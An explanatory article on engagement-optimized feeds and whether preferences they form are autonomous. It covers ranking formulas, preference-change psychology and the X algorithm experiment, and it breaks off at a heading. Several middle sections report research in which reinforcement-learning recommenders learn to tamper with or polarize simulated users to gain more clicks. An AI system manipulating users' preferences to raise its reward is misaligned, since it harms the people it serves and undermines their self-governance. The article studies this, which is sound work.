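# Are preferences formed by engagement-optimized feeds autonomous?

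## What is an engagement-optimized feed, and what does it mean to defer to a preference?

An engagement-optimized feed is a list of posts or videos that a platform selects for each user and orders mainly by how likely that user is to react to them. Examples include Facebook's News Feed, TikTok and X's For You timeline. In the industry, "engagement" means the reactions a platform records: clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it as ordinary behaviour on a platform that people take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Under this definition, behaviour can count as engagement even if it doesn't actually correlate with value.

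An engagement-optimized feed shows a person some things every day and leaves most things out, so it may change what that person likes, believes and habitually does. If it does, are the new preferences still the person's own? And should friends, platforms and governments respect them as they would any others? Answering either question requires knowing something about how feeds choose what to show, and being clear about the words "preference", "autonomy" and "deference", each of which people use for several different things.

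### From millions of posts to one list

A recommender system is the software that chooses what a feed shows. Companies keep the details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. They found the same four stages on many platforms.

First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, typically once for all users. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 items that might interest one user. Where people follow accounts, most candidates may be new posts from those accounts; elsewhere, a smaller, less computationally demanding version of the main prediction model picks them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that this step has to be crude because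 the pool can contain billions of items. The step still matters, because users cannot react to posts it leaves out.

At the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate a score and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. It then re-ranks them, taking the whole list into account, because otherwise one news story or prolific author could fill the screen. Instagram, for instance, has lowered the scores of successive posts by the same author on its Explore page.

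The feed ranks candidate posts by predicted engagement. For each post, a machine-learning model trained on records of past behaviour estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, describes this inference as actuarial. The feed ranks a post by how people with similar histories treated similar posts, much as an insurer prices a young driver by the accidents of other young drivers. The feed's categories are much harder to interpret than an insurer's, however, and often neither users nor engineers know what they are.

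### Scoring three posts

A formula turns these probabilities into one score. Thorburn and colleagues call it a value model, and they give a simplified version, which Brown reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" stands for probability. The positive terms are predictions about the user, and the negative terms are estimates about the post, such as the chance that it comes from a fake account. The negative terms lower the post's score for every user.

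Suppose three posts reach the ranking stage for a user called Ines: a friend's holiday photograph, a stranger's post saying that anyone who puts cream in carbonara should be banned from kitchens, and a clickbait headline about what an actress looks like now. The numbers below are invented. Viewing time is in minutes, and the example assumes no suspicion of fake accounts or bad news.

| Post | Pr(like) | Pr(comment) | Pr(share) | Viewing time | Pr(clickbait) | Score |
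|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Carbonara post | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Actress headline | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.60 | −4.43 |

The photograph gets 0.30 for likes, 0.06 for comments, 0.05 for shares and 0.40 for viewing time. The carbonara post gets only 0.04 for likes, but it ranks first because it gets 0.75 for comments, 0.20 for shares and the same 0.40 for viewing time. People similar to Ines seldom like such a post but often comment on it, perhaps to say that it is rude and wrong. The formula has no term for why they comment. The headline would have beaten both on engagement alone, with 1.57, because people linger on it, but the clickbait penalty subtracts 6 points. Even a 2% estimated chance that it was clickbait would have dropped it just below the carbonara post.

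The order depends heavily on the weights, which people at the company choose, either directly or by choosing the procedure that sets them. In their review *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the industry and academic researchers Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares. If we remove the same two terms from the simplified formula, the photograph scores higher, 0.70 to 0.44, even though nothing about Ines has changed. The company also has to adjust the weights when it changes the design of the screen. Thorburn and colleagues note that if a platform enlarges its like button, people press it more readily, and a like is then weaker evidence of what they value.

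A real formula has the same form but more terms. X, formerly Twitter, published the code behind its For You timeline in August 2026, including the parameters that weight each signal, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A blog analysis of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. These weights multiply the predicted probability of each action, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Few people ever report anything, so the weight on reporting must be large for that prediction to noticeably affect the score.

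If only likes and replies counted, X's August weights would give Ines's photograph 0.25 and the carbonara post 1.27, a much wider gap than before. But X also subtracts for predicted annoyance. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the code by the commentator Mick, puts the weight for marking a post "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December. At the August weight, a 3% chance that Ines would press that button cancels the carbonara post's entire score. Mick also found that the public code was missing a switch used in the ranking, so scores calculated from the published formula may not exactly match the feed people see.

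No real platform ranks by engagement alone, as Thorburn and colleagues say. Several people who work on Instagram's policies write in Lawfare that ranking also draws on how recent a post is and on what users say in surveys. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Cunningham and colleagues report much the same from a workshop with people from seven platforms. Five of the seven already surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Most also gave substantial weight to quality scores.

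Companies have a commercial reason for this restraint, since showing people less of what they would click on today may keep them coming back for longer. Ranking by predicted engagement does keep people on a platform. Twitter users whom the company left on a roughly chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranked feeds. However, when Facebook removed some of the quality terms for a random group of users, their activity rose slightly in the first month but was lower than other users' after two years.

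"Maximizing engagement" can mean several things inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the firm's headline goals, the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two of testing, and the terms in the ranking formula. A firm may rank posts by predicted clicks and replies while judging its own success by how many people return each day. The ranking formula determines how engagement-optimized a feed is.

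### Preferences

A preference is a lasting disposition to favour some things over others. Ines's fondness for cooking videos is a taste, her conviction that restaurants overcharge is a belief, and her reaching for the phone on waking is a habit. A feed might affect all three. Evidence can correct her belief if it is false, but it can't refute her taste in the same way. Her habit may continue after she has stopped enjoying it and decided that it does her no good. An experiment showing that a feed changes one of the three doesn't show that it changes the others.

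A stated preference is what a person says she wants when asked, while a revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from her behavior. The term "revealed" makes this inference sound more reliable than it is. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. He may also have found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because his wife was talking to him. The record shows the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not disclose what people prefer, and that one also needs introspection and discussion.

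Stray and colleagues warn that a survey's wording can change the answers, and that respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. Platforms also have many orders of magnitude more behavioural records than survey responses, which partly explains why they rely on behaviour. But surveys can reveal second-order desires, meaning desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. Clicks cannot reveal such a desire, because a person who has it may scroll exactly as long as a person who does not.

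A preference is feed-formed if the person would not have it, or would hold it much less strongly, without the feed's selection of content. Whether that is true depends on what she would have done instead. Ines might have spent the time on a chronological feed, in front of the television, or with a neighbour who gardens. Each alternative gives a different baseline, the set of preferences against which to measure the feed's influence. The feed may also not have formed the preference at all. If Ines now watches Mongolian throat singing every evening, we can't tell from her viewing history whether she acquired the taste from the feed or had a latent preference, one that was already there but had never had an occasion to show.

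### Autonomy

Autonomy means governing oneself by motives that are one's own. Theories differ on what makes a motive one's own. In some, it depends on whether the person endorses the motive, and in historical accounts it also depends on how she came to have it. Few theories require freedom from influence, since nobody forms their tastes without it. People are also entitled to make mistakes, and a mistaken choice can still be autonomous. A person can be autonomous in some parts of her life but not others. She may run a business and raise children as she sees fit, yet not govern the hour she spends scrolling at night.

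### Four kinds of deference

To defer to a preference is to treat it as a reason to act on it, or to leave it alone, without first judging whether it is good. A waiter who brings the steak well done, as ordered, defers to the customer's preference. People who disagree about whether feed-formed preferences deserve deference may have quite different acts in mind.

The least demanding form of deference is non-interference, which means letting people do what they want, whatever others think of it. A father who dislikes his grown son's taste for gambling videos but leaves the son's phone alone defers in this way. His reason would usually be that the son has a right to run his own life. That reason still holds if he learns that the taste is foolish or that the son picked it up from bad company.

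A different way to defer to a preference is to treat it as evidence of what is good for the person. Economists do this when they count people as better off for getting what they chose, and so does anyone who buys a birthday present from a wish list. This kind of deference depends on the person being a decent judge of what suits her, so facts about how she came to choose can weaken the case for it. Stray and colleagues list several factors that make behaviour differ from underlying preference, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations.

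Deference takes a different form in collective decisions, such as elections and public consultations, which count each participant's preference alongside everyone else's. Election officials don't ask voters how they formed their opinions, and few people would want them to. Each preference counts because the participants have equal standing and must all live with the result, so a preference can deserve to be counted even if it is poor evidence of what is good for anyone. But the count seems less fair if one interested party has manufactured many of the preferences.

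Finally, a designer can make a preference the target of a system. An engagement-optimized feed targets revealed preferences, and a feed that ranks by predicted survey answers targets stated ones. This goes well beyond permitting a preference, because the system searches for material to satisfy it, for millions of people at once, and does not stop when the user has had enough unless someone has built that into the score. Also, if watching videos strengthens a user's wish for more of them, a rising score does not show that the system is serving a wish she had before using the feed.

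A preference can merit one kind of deference but not another. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to thwart a user's expressed intention to watch dieting videos if it can infer that she has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. They leave the question open. "Thwart" could mean blocking her searches, which would be interference, or declining to fill her feed with dieting videos, which would not be, because she could still look for them. If she is an adult, one may think that she is free to search for the videos and watch them, but also that her wish is poor evidence of what is good for her and a terrible target for a system that can supply a hundred such videos in a night. Her vote would still count as much as anyone else's in a public vote on whether to restrict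 the videos.

Some people would argue that we don't owe her even non-interference, because the wish comes from her illness and not from her. This claim about autonomy needs a theory of autonomy to support it, and even if it were true, it wouldn't justify taking away her vote.

So far the example does not depend on where her wish came from. Suppose she had no interest in dieting until the feed began showing her videos about it. That seems to change little about her ballot or her freedom to search. But it weakens the platform's case for continuing to show her such videos, because the platform would be justifying its selection by a preference that its selection had produced.

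## How could a feed change what people want?

The dieting example supposed that a feed could give someone a new wish. Psychologists have studied several processes that could do this, though mostly in laboratories and over short periods. Computer scientists have since built some of these processes into mathematical models of feeds and users to see where small changes might lead after many rounds.

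### From seeing to wanting

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if nothing good comes of it, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the studies whose conditions are most like a feed. In one, people looked at pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in various proportions. Each further viewing of a shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Much of the other research uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, so it is a poor guide to how someone will react to her fortieth video about dieting.

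In reinforcement, people and animals repeat actions that have been rewarded, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner's hungry rat did when pressing a button released food. Curmei and colleagues suggest that in a feed, the effect depends on surprise. A video that is better than a user has come to expect pulls her taste towards videos of that kind, and a disappointing one pushes it away. They admit that this is a loose adaptation, because Skinner's school studied behaviour and not preferences. Reinforcement might lead someone to open an app forty times a day because one visit in ten is funny, even if she likes it no better than she did a year ago.

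Habits can also form without any change in liking. If Ines opens the app every morning when she wakes, waking may start to prompt her to reach for the phone, whether or not she expects to enjoy what she finds. A feed that is usually worth opening could strengthen this habit. Most mathematical models of feeds describe which videos a user prefers but have no term for the cue that made her pick up the phone.

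Satisfaction also wears off. In the studies that Curmei and colleagues collect, listeners rated a song about 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds, and ratings of a painting fell about 12 points over three fifteen-second viewings. Psychologists who study this adaptation think people return to a baseline taste after a while. If they are right, that limits how much exposure can change people's preferences. But a person who tires quickly of each song has a reason to want another, and a feed can supply it at once.

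In biased assimilation, people move towards content they already agree with and away from content they dislike. Suppose Ines mildly suspects that restaurants overcharge. An article about a £9 bowl of olives strengthens her suspicion, and so does an article defending restaurants, because it irritates her.

A feed can also change what a person sees for years without changing her tastes. If it shows Ines a stranger's post and she follows the stranger, that account's new posts become candidates for her feed from then on. They would still appear if the platform switched her to a chronological feed. An observer could easily mistake this lasting change in what she reads for a change in her taste.

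### A loop between the feed and its user

These processes matter more because a feed learns from behaviour that it has already influenced. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes this loop. The system recommends some items, and people are then more likely to rate those items than others. It estimates each user's tastes from their ratings and uses that estimate to choose the next items. After ten rounds, its estimate of a user's tastes depends on all its earlier recommendations.

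The following example uses invented numbers. A feed offers Ines only throat-singing and cooking videos, starting with equal numbers of each. She watches a singing video with probability 0.6 when it appears, and a cooking video with probability 0.4. Each day after the first, the share of singing videos in the feed equals their share of the videos she watched the day before. Her taste follows the exposure rule in Curmei and colleagues' paper, which moves a person's taste a fixed fraction of the way, here one tenth, towards whatever she sees.

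On the first day, 60% of what she watches is singing, so on the second day the feed shows her 60 singing videos and 40 cooking videos. Her probability of watching a singing video has fallen to 0.59, because the first day's even mix contained less singing than she would have chosen. On average, she watches 0.59 × 60 = 35.4 singing videos and 0.41 × 40 = 16.4 cooking videos. Singing is now 68% of what she watches, so it makes up 68% of the third day's feed.

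| Day | Singing in the feed | Ines's probability of watching a singing video | Singing in the feed if her taste had stayed at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.59 | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.59 | 69% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.60 | 77% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.64 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.74 | 97% |
| 20 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% |

By the sixth day the feed is 88% singing, and it would have been even if her taste had never changed. The feed mistakenly treats the number of singing videos she watched as a measure of her taste, when she watched so many partly because it showed her so many. Her taste catches up later, and by the twentieth day a feed of only throat singing suits her rather well. Someone with only her viewing history from the first six days could not tell whether her taste had changed.

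A more careful feed would divide the number of videos of each kind that she watched by the number it showed her. For the second day, that gives 0.59 and 0.41, which are correct. *Breaking Feedback Loops* offers a general correction for such loops. But even if the feed correctly estimates her taste on day twenty, it has helped form that taste.

The counting mistake alone can have considerable effects on a larger scale. In simulations reported in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), popular items became more dominant with each round, and the mix of genres in users' profiles moved away from where it started.

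### Two models of self-reinforcing taste

In the exposure rule, Ines's taste moves towards whatever she sees. In other models, the movement depends on whether she likes it. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary of research at Facebook, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) assume that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from items that don't. They found that, without intervention, even a mild drift pushes the probability that a user likes an item towards 1 if she was favourable to it at the start and towards 0 if she was not. They call this preference amplification. It is stronger when the system sticks closely to its highest-scoring items. It can also happen with rare content, so a user with some initial liking for a rare kind of harmful video gets more and more of it.

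Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, build their model on biased assimilation. They represent a user's tastes as an arrow p of length one, and each item as an arrow q of the same length. The user's affinity for the item, written p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After she has watched the item, her tastes become

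new p = p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length one.

The number η (eta) measures how impressionable she is. If she likes the item, her arrow turns towards it, and if she dislikes it, her arrow turns away. Suppose η is 0.2 and the feed keeps showing her an item for which her affinity starts at 0.1. Her affinity rises to 0.53 after ten rounds and 0.97 after twenty. A feed would barely need to learn the tastes of users like this, because it could pick anything they didn't dislike and show it until they loved it.

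Because the arrow always has length one, her taste stops moving when it matches the item, whereas in the Facebook model it never settles. If each user keeps getting the item nearest to her tastes, people whose tastes once varied end up clustered around whatever the platform happens to stock, rather than split into two hostile camps. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". Always showing a user her closest match pulls her tastes towards it. A platform could leave her tastes roughly unchanged by choosing at random among several items whose pulls cancel out, provided that it had varied enough content and knew her original tastes.

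Both models leave out a lot. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push tastes the other way. Curmei and colleagues object that in the Facebook model the system's estimate of a user's tastes directly affects those tastes, when presumably only what she sees can do that. The Facebook work includes one experiment on real users of a large video platform. The researchers lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who had been seeing a lot of them, and overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing these people more such videos than they wanted, but it doesn't show that the system had given them the taste.

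Users may also resist a feed's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who notice when their opinions have moved too far from where they started, and who click less each time this happens. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions are far enough from their original views, they eventually stop clicking, and the feed can influence them only through their friends. But this defence requires a person to remember what she used to think and to want to go on thinking it, so someone who is glad of her new taste for throat singing has no reason to click less.

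### Short-sighted and long-horizon ranking

The formula that ranked the carbonara post above the holiday photograph was short-sighted, because it scored each post by the immediate reactions it was likely to get. A platform can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to increase the total reward over many steps. Such a system can credit a post for what the user does later. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on simulated users.

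In the model, users and items are vectors, or lists of numbers, and a user with preferences u gets engagement u·x from an item x. The simulation uses two-dimensional vectors of length one, so a single angle describes a taste. At each step, the system offers a mix of items, the user picks one that is likely to suit her, and then her preferences change. The rule for this change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. Users shift towards tastes they expect the next feed to satisfy, and they predict the next feed from what was most common in the last one.

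Preferences would change somewhat under any feed, so Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline. They say the ideal baseline would be how preferences would evolve in a person who could see and take in all available content. Since nobody can do that, they use a feed that selects content at random, and they call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Calling these shifts natural does not show whether they are better than others.

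To measure how far a feed has moved someone from a baseline, they use the formula

D = sum over all steps of the expected value of (x·u − x·u′).

Here x is the item she chose from the feed, u is her preferences under that feed, and u′ is the preferences she would have had under the baseline. Suppose the feed has moved her taste to 270° and she picks an item at 270°, which is worth 1 to her. If a random feed would have moved her taste to 80° instead, the same item would have been worth −0.98 to her, so this step adds 1.98 to the distance. Because the measure compares the value of the same items under two sets of preferences, a user could change a great deal without raising it if she would have enjoyed those items just as much under the baseline.

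They also trained penalized versions of both systems. A penalized system is rewarded equally for engagement as measured by the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under a random feed. The table gives the total value of what users watched, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| System | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
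|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what its users ended up watching had no value by the preferences they started with. The penalty largely fixed this, but it cut engagement by almost 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than even the ordinary short-sighted system's score. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree.

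A real platform can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 10,000 simulated histories of offers and choices. Its estimates ranked the penalized and unpenalized long-horizon systems correctly, but they overestimated the unpenalized system's total for the three values, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

The numbers are weak evidence about real feeds, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulated world in which a feed gains reward by shifting users' preferences. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users choose most consistently at 270°, so they are most rewarding to serve there. Under a random feed, they mostly drift towards 80°, where they are less rewarding. Curmei and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues' paper never discusses whether the theory of chosen preferences fits people using a feed.

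### How a system can profit from changing its users

A system that optimizes for long-term engagement can increase it by changing users' tastes whenever some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The platform may have more content for one taste, or people with that taste may react more strongly or predictably. If early recommendations can move a user towards that taste, the later clicks make up for any lost along the way. A system that learns from total engagement can find a sequence of recommendations that does this by trial and error, even if no one intended it.

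*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which an algorithm learned to change users' preferences. It recommended 30 political posts to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Based on research suggesting that opposing views can harden people's own, the simulation assumed that each time users saw a post from the other side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for either of the others. The algorithm tested such users with left-wing and centrist posts, then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and filled the second half of the session with left-wing posts.

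Showing this user right-wing posts first can produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts alone would get 12 clicks on average, because the user's probability of clicking on each is 0.4. If seven right-wing posts are enough to raise that probability to 0.75, the highest value the simulation allowed, then showing those seven followed by 23 left-wing posts would get about 18 clicks, 0.7 from the right-wing posts and 17.25 from the left-wing ones. The algorithm could not polarize centrist users, so it served the tastes they already had.

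Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a system that could learn to tamper with its users and one that does. A system could learn to tamper if its recommendations can change users' tastes in a way that brings more reward later. It actually tampers if it recommends something it would not have recommended if its choices had no effect on tastes. Their simulated system tampered each time they retrained it, although a crude rule that chose at random for ten posts and then kept to the most-clicked source got about as much reward. They note that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform.

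A short-sighted system isn't rewarded for later clicks, so its training doesn't normally favour posts that make users easier to please. It may still change users as a by-product of showing them posts. The feed in the throat-singing example only copied the previous day's viewing, and Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted system moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a similar result mathematically. They study an algorithm that assumes users' tastes are fixed when they actually move towards what it recommends. The less the algorithm tries other items, the more it can polarize users.

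Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system that predicts clicks can score better either by predicting well or by having more predictable users. Rewarding the system only for immediate results should remove the incentive to make users more predictable, but it doesn't always. In a simple game where giving up some reward now brought more on the next turn, one system trained this way kept giving up the immediate reward in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues also trained twenty such recommenders on a toy news feed, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best every ten steps. This selection could favor recommenders that happened to have made their users more predictable. Accuracy rose sooner than it did without selection, and users' interests changed faster and further. Moving recommenders between groups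 of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in simpler tests but not in the news feed.

A company does something similar when it tests versions of its ranking system on different users and keeps the version that brings people back most often. If the tests last long enough for tastes to change, a version could win by changing them, even if every version ranks only by today's clicks.

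### Long-horizon learning in real feeds

Models and simulations show what could happen if real people changed the way simulated people do, but not that any platform has changed anyone's tastes. Curmei and colleagues cite audits of real systems that did not find the strong extremism and polarization that some of the theory predicts.

Companies have, however, tried long-horizon learning on real users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues cited work on reinforcement learning led by YouTube and Meta. The Chinese video company Kuaishou later tested a system that learns the long-run value of matching a user with a particular author. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the system ran on the short-video feeds of a fifth of users in late 2024 and raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *RecoMind*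 (2025) reports a larger gain from a test on 40 million users of a video platform, where reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% compared with ranking one step at a time. But its horizon was a single session, which leaves little time to change a user's tastes.

Pinterest, where people save images called pins, has taken a simpler approach. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning is still difficult to deploy, partly because it needs so much data and must choose among so many items. They give a pin credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later actions, and penalise it if people open it and leave within a second. To choose which signals to reward, they looked for behaviour that preceded occasional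 users becoming regular ones. Pinterest now uses these rewards in its home feed, related pins, search and notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, in which Pinterest ranked pins partly by whether people would come back to them after saving them. Clicks on saved pins rose by about 1%.

These tests measured watching, saving and returning, which would go up whether a system found people better videos and pictures or made people easier to please.

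## Do feeds change political beliefs?

Surveys can show whether a feed has changed anyone's mind, which watch time cannot. Several groups of researchers have randomly altered people's feeds and then asked them about politics. Most of these experiments tested the effects of leaving an engagement-optimized feed or seeing a modified one. An experiment on X also tested the effects of starting to use one, which were very different from the effects of stopping.

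### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The Following tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The For You tab reordered those posts, hid some and added posts by strangers. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without X's involvement. They asked American users which tab they used, then randomly assigned each to one of the two. They paid participants $2.50 to keep to the assigned feed and return for a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people completed. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

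Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed. Effects are in percentage points, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (95% confidence interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
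|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has an anti-Zelensky view | 33.4% | 40.9% | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 2.3 (−0.1 to 4.8) | 12.5% | 11.8% |

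People who switched the algorithm on gave more weight to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to object to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The confidence intervals are wide, and several come close to zero. The firmest result is for an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of conservatism to about the 55th.

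The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The combined measure of the two changed by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, whether people switched the algorithm on or off. Judith Möller, a professor who assessed the experiment in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, calls this pattern typical of media effects. Television and newspapers also influence which issues people find important, while party identification is harder to change. Most of the change on X seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

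Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of the political attitudes. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, calculated from the reported p-value. If leaving the algorithm had undone the effect of joining it, the figure would have been about −0.12. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference.

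### Why leaving might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see on each feed. News organizations wrote 27% of the posts on the chronological feed but only 11% on the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was higher on the algorithmic feed, at 27% compared with 22%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts the algorithm selected averaged nearly five times as many likes.

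People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts also appear in their chronological feed. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment. Among those who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

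Other research suggests that such changes could last. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 Twitter followers of accounts that spread health misinformation and found that only 0.52% unfollowed them each month. At that rate, 94% would still be following after a year. The accounts people follow also seem to affect how they feel about the other party. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* describes experiments in which people on X were paid to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Participants' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months.

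But the experiment on X did not observe persistence directly. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, and the researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the experiment, from the 2,387 participants who agreed to share them. Those who left the algorithm ended up following much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed on it, and the researchers infer from this that people kept following the same accounts. In its summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the University of St.Gallen says that this continued following "explains" the asymmetry, whereas the researchers say in the paper only that it helps to explain it.

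The table fits their account fairly well. The three groups who had used the algorithm gave similar answers about Zelensky, at 40.2%, 40.9% and 41.0%, while those who stayed on the chronological feed were at 33.4%. The answers about Republican priorities follow the same pattern. Perhaps seven weeks on the algorithm had the same effect on newcomers that it had on the others long before.

The two groups are difficult to compare because For You was the default, and the 24% who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. When the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, the asymmetry remained. The researchers also used these characteristics to predict who would have started on the chronological feed, and found that people who resembled its users did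 not respond differently from others.

These checks can't rule out differences that nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stronger desire for control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithmic one. If so, the 580 people who switched the algorithm on may have reacted differently from most users when they first encountered it. Comparing them with the 626 who stayed on the chronological feed is still valid, because people were assigned at random to switch or stay.

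New opinions might also persist regardless of which accounts people follow. If an article persuades Ines that restaurants overcharge, she won't necessarily change her mind back when she stops reading about restaurants. Researchers could test which explanation is right by switching people's algorithm on for some weeks, then switching it off for everyone and removing the newly followed accounts for half of them. If only that half drifted back towards their old opinions, the accounts would be sustaining the new ones.

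The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes the shift as a by-product of competition for attention. He says the algorithm promoted posts that got many reactions, which happened to be more conservative at the time, and that a similar algorithm in another country might favour the left. Gauthier and colleagues are more open to the possibility that the preferences of a platform's owner play a role. They also say more evidence is needed on what happens when people switch on an algorithm elsewhere.

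### The Facebook and Instagram experiment

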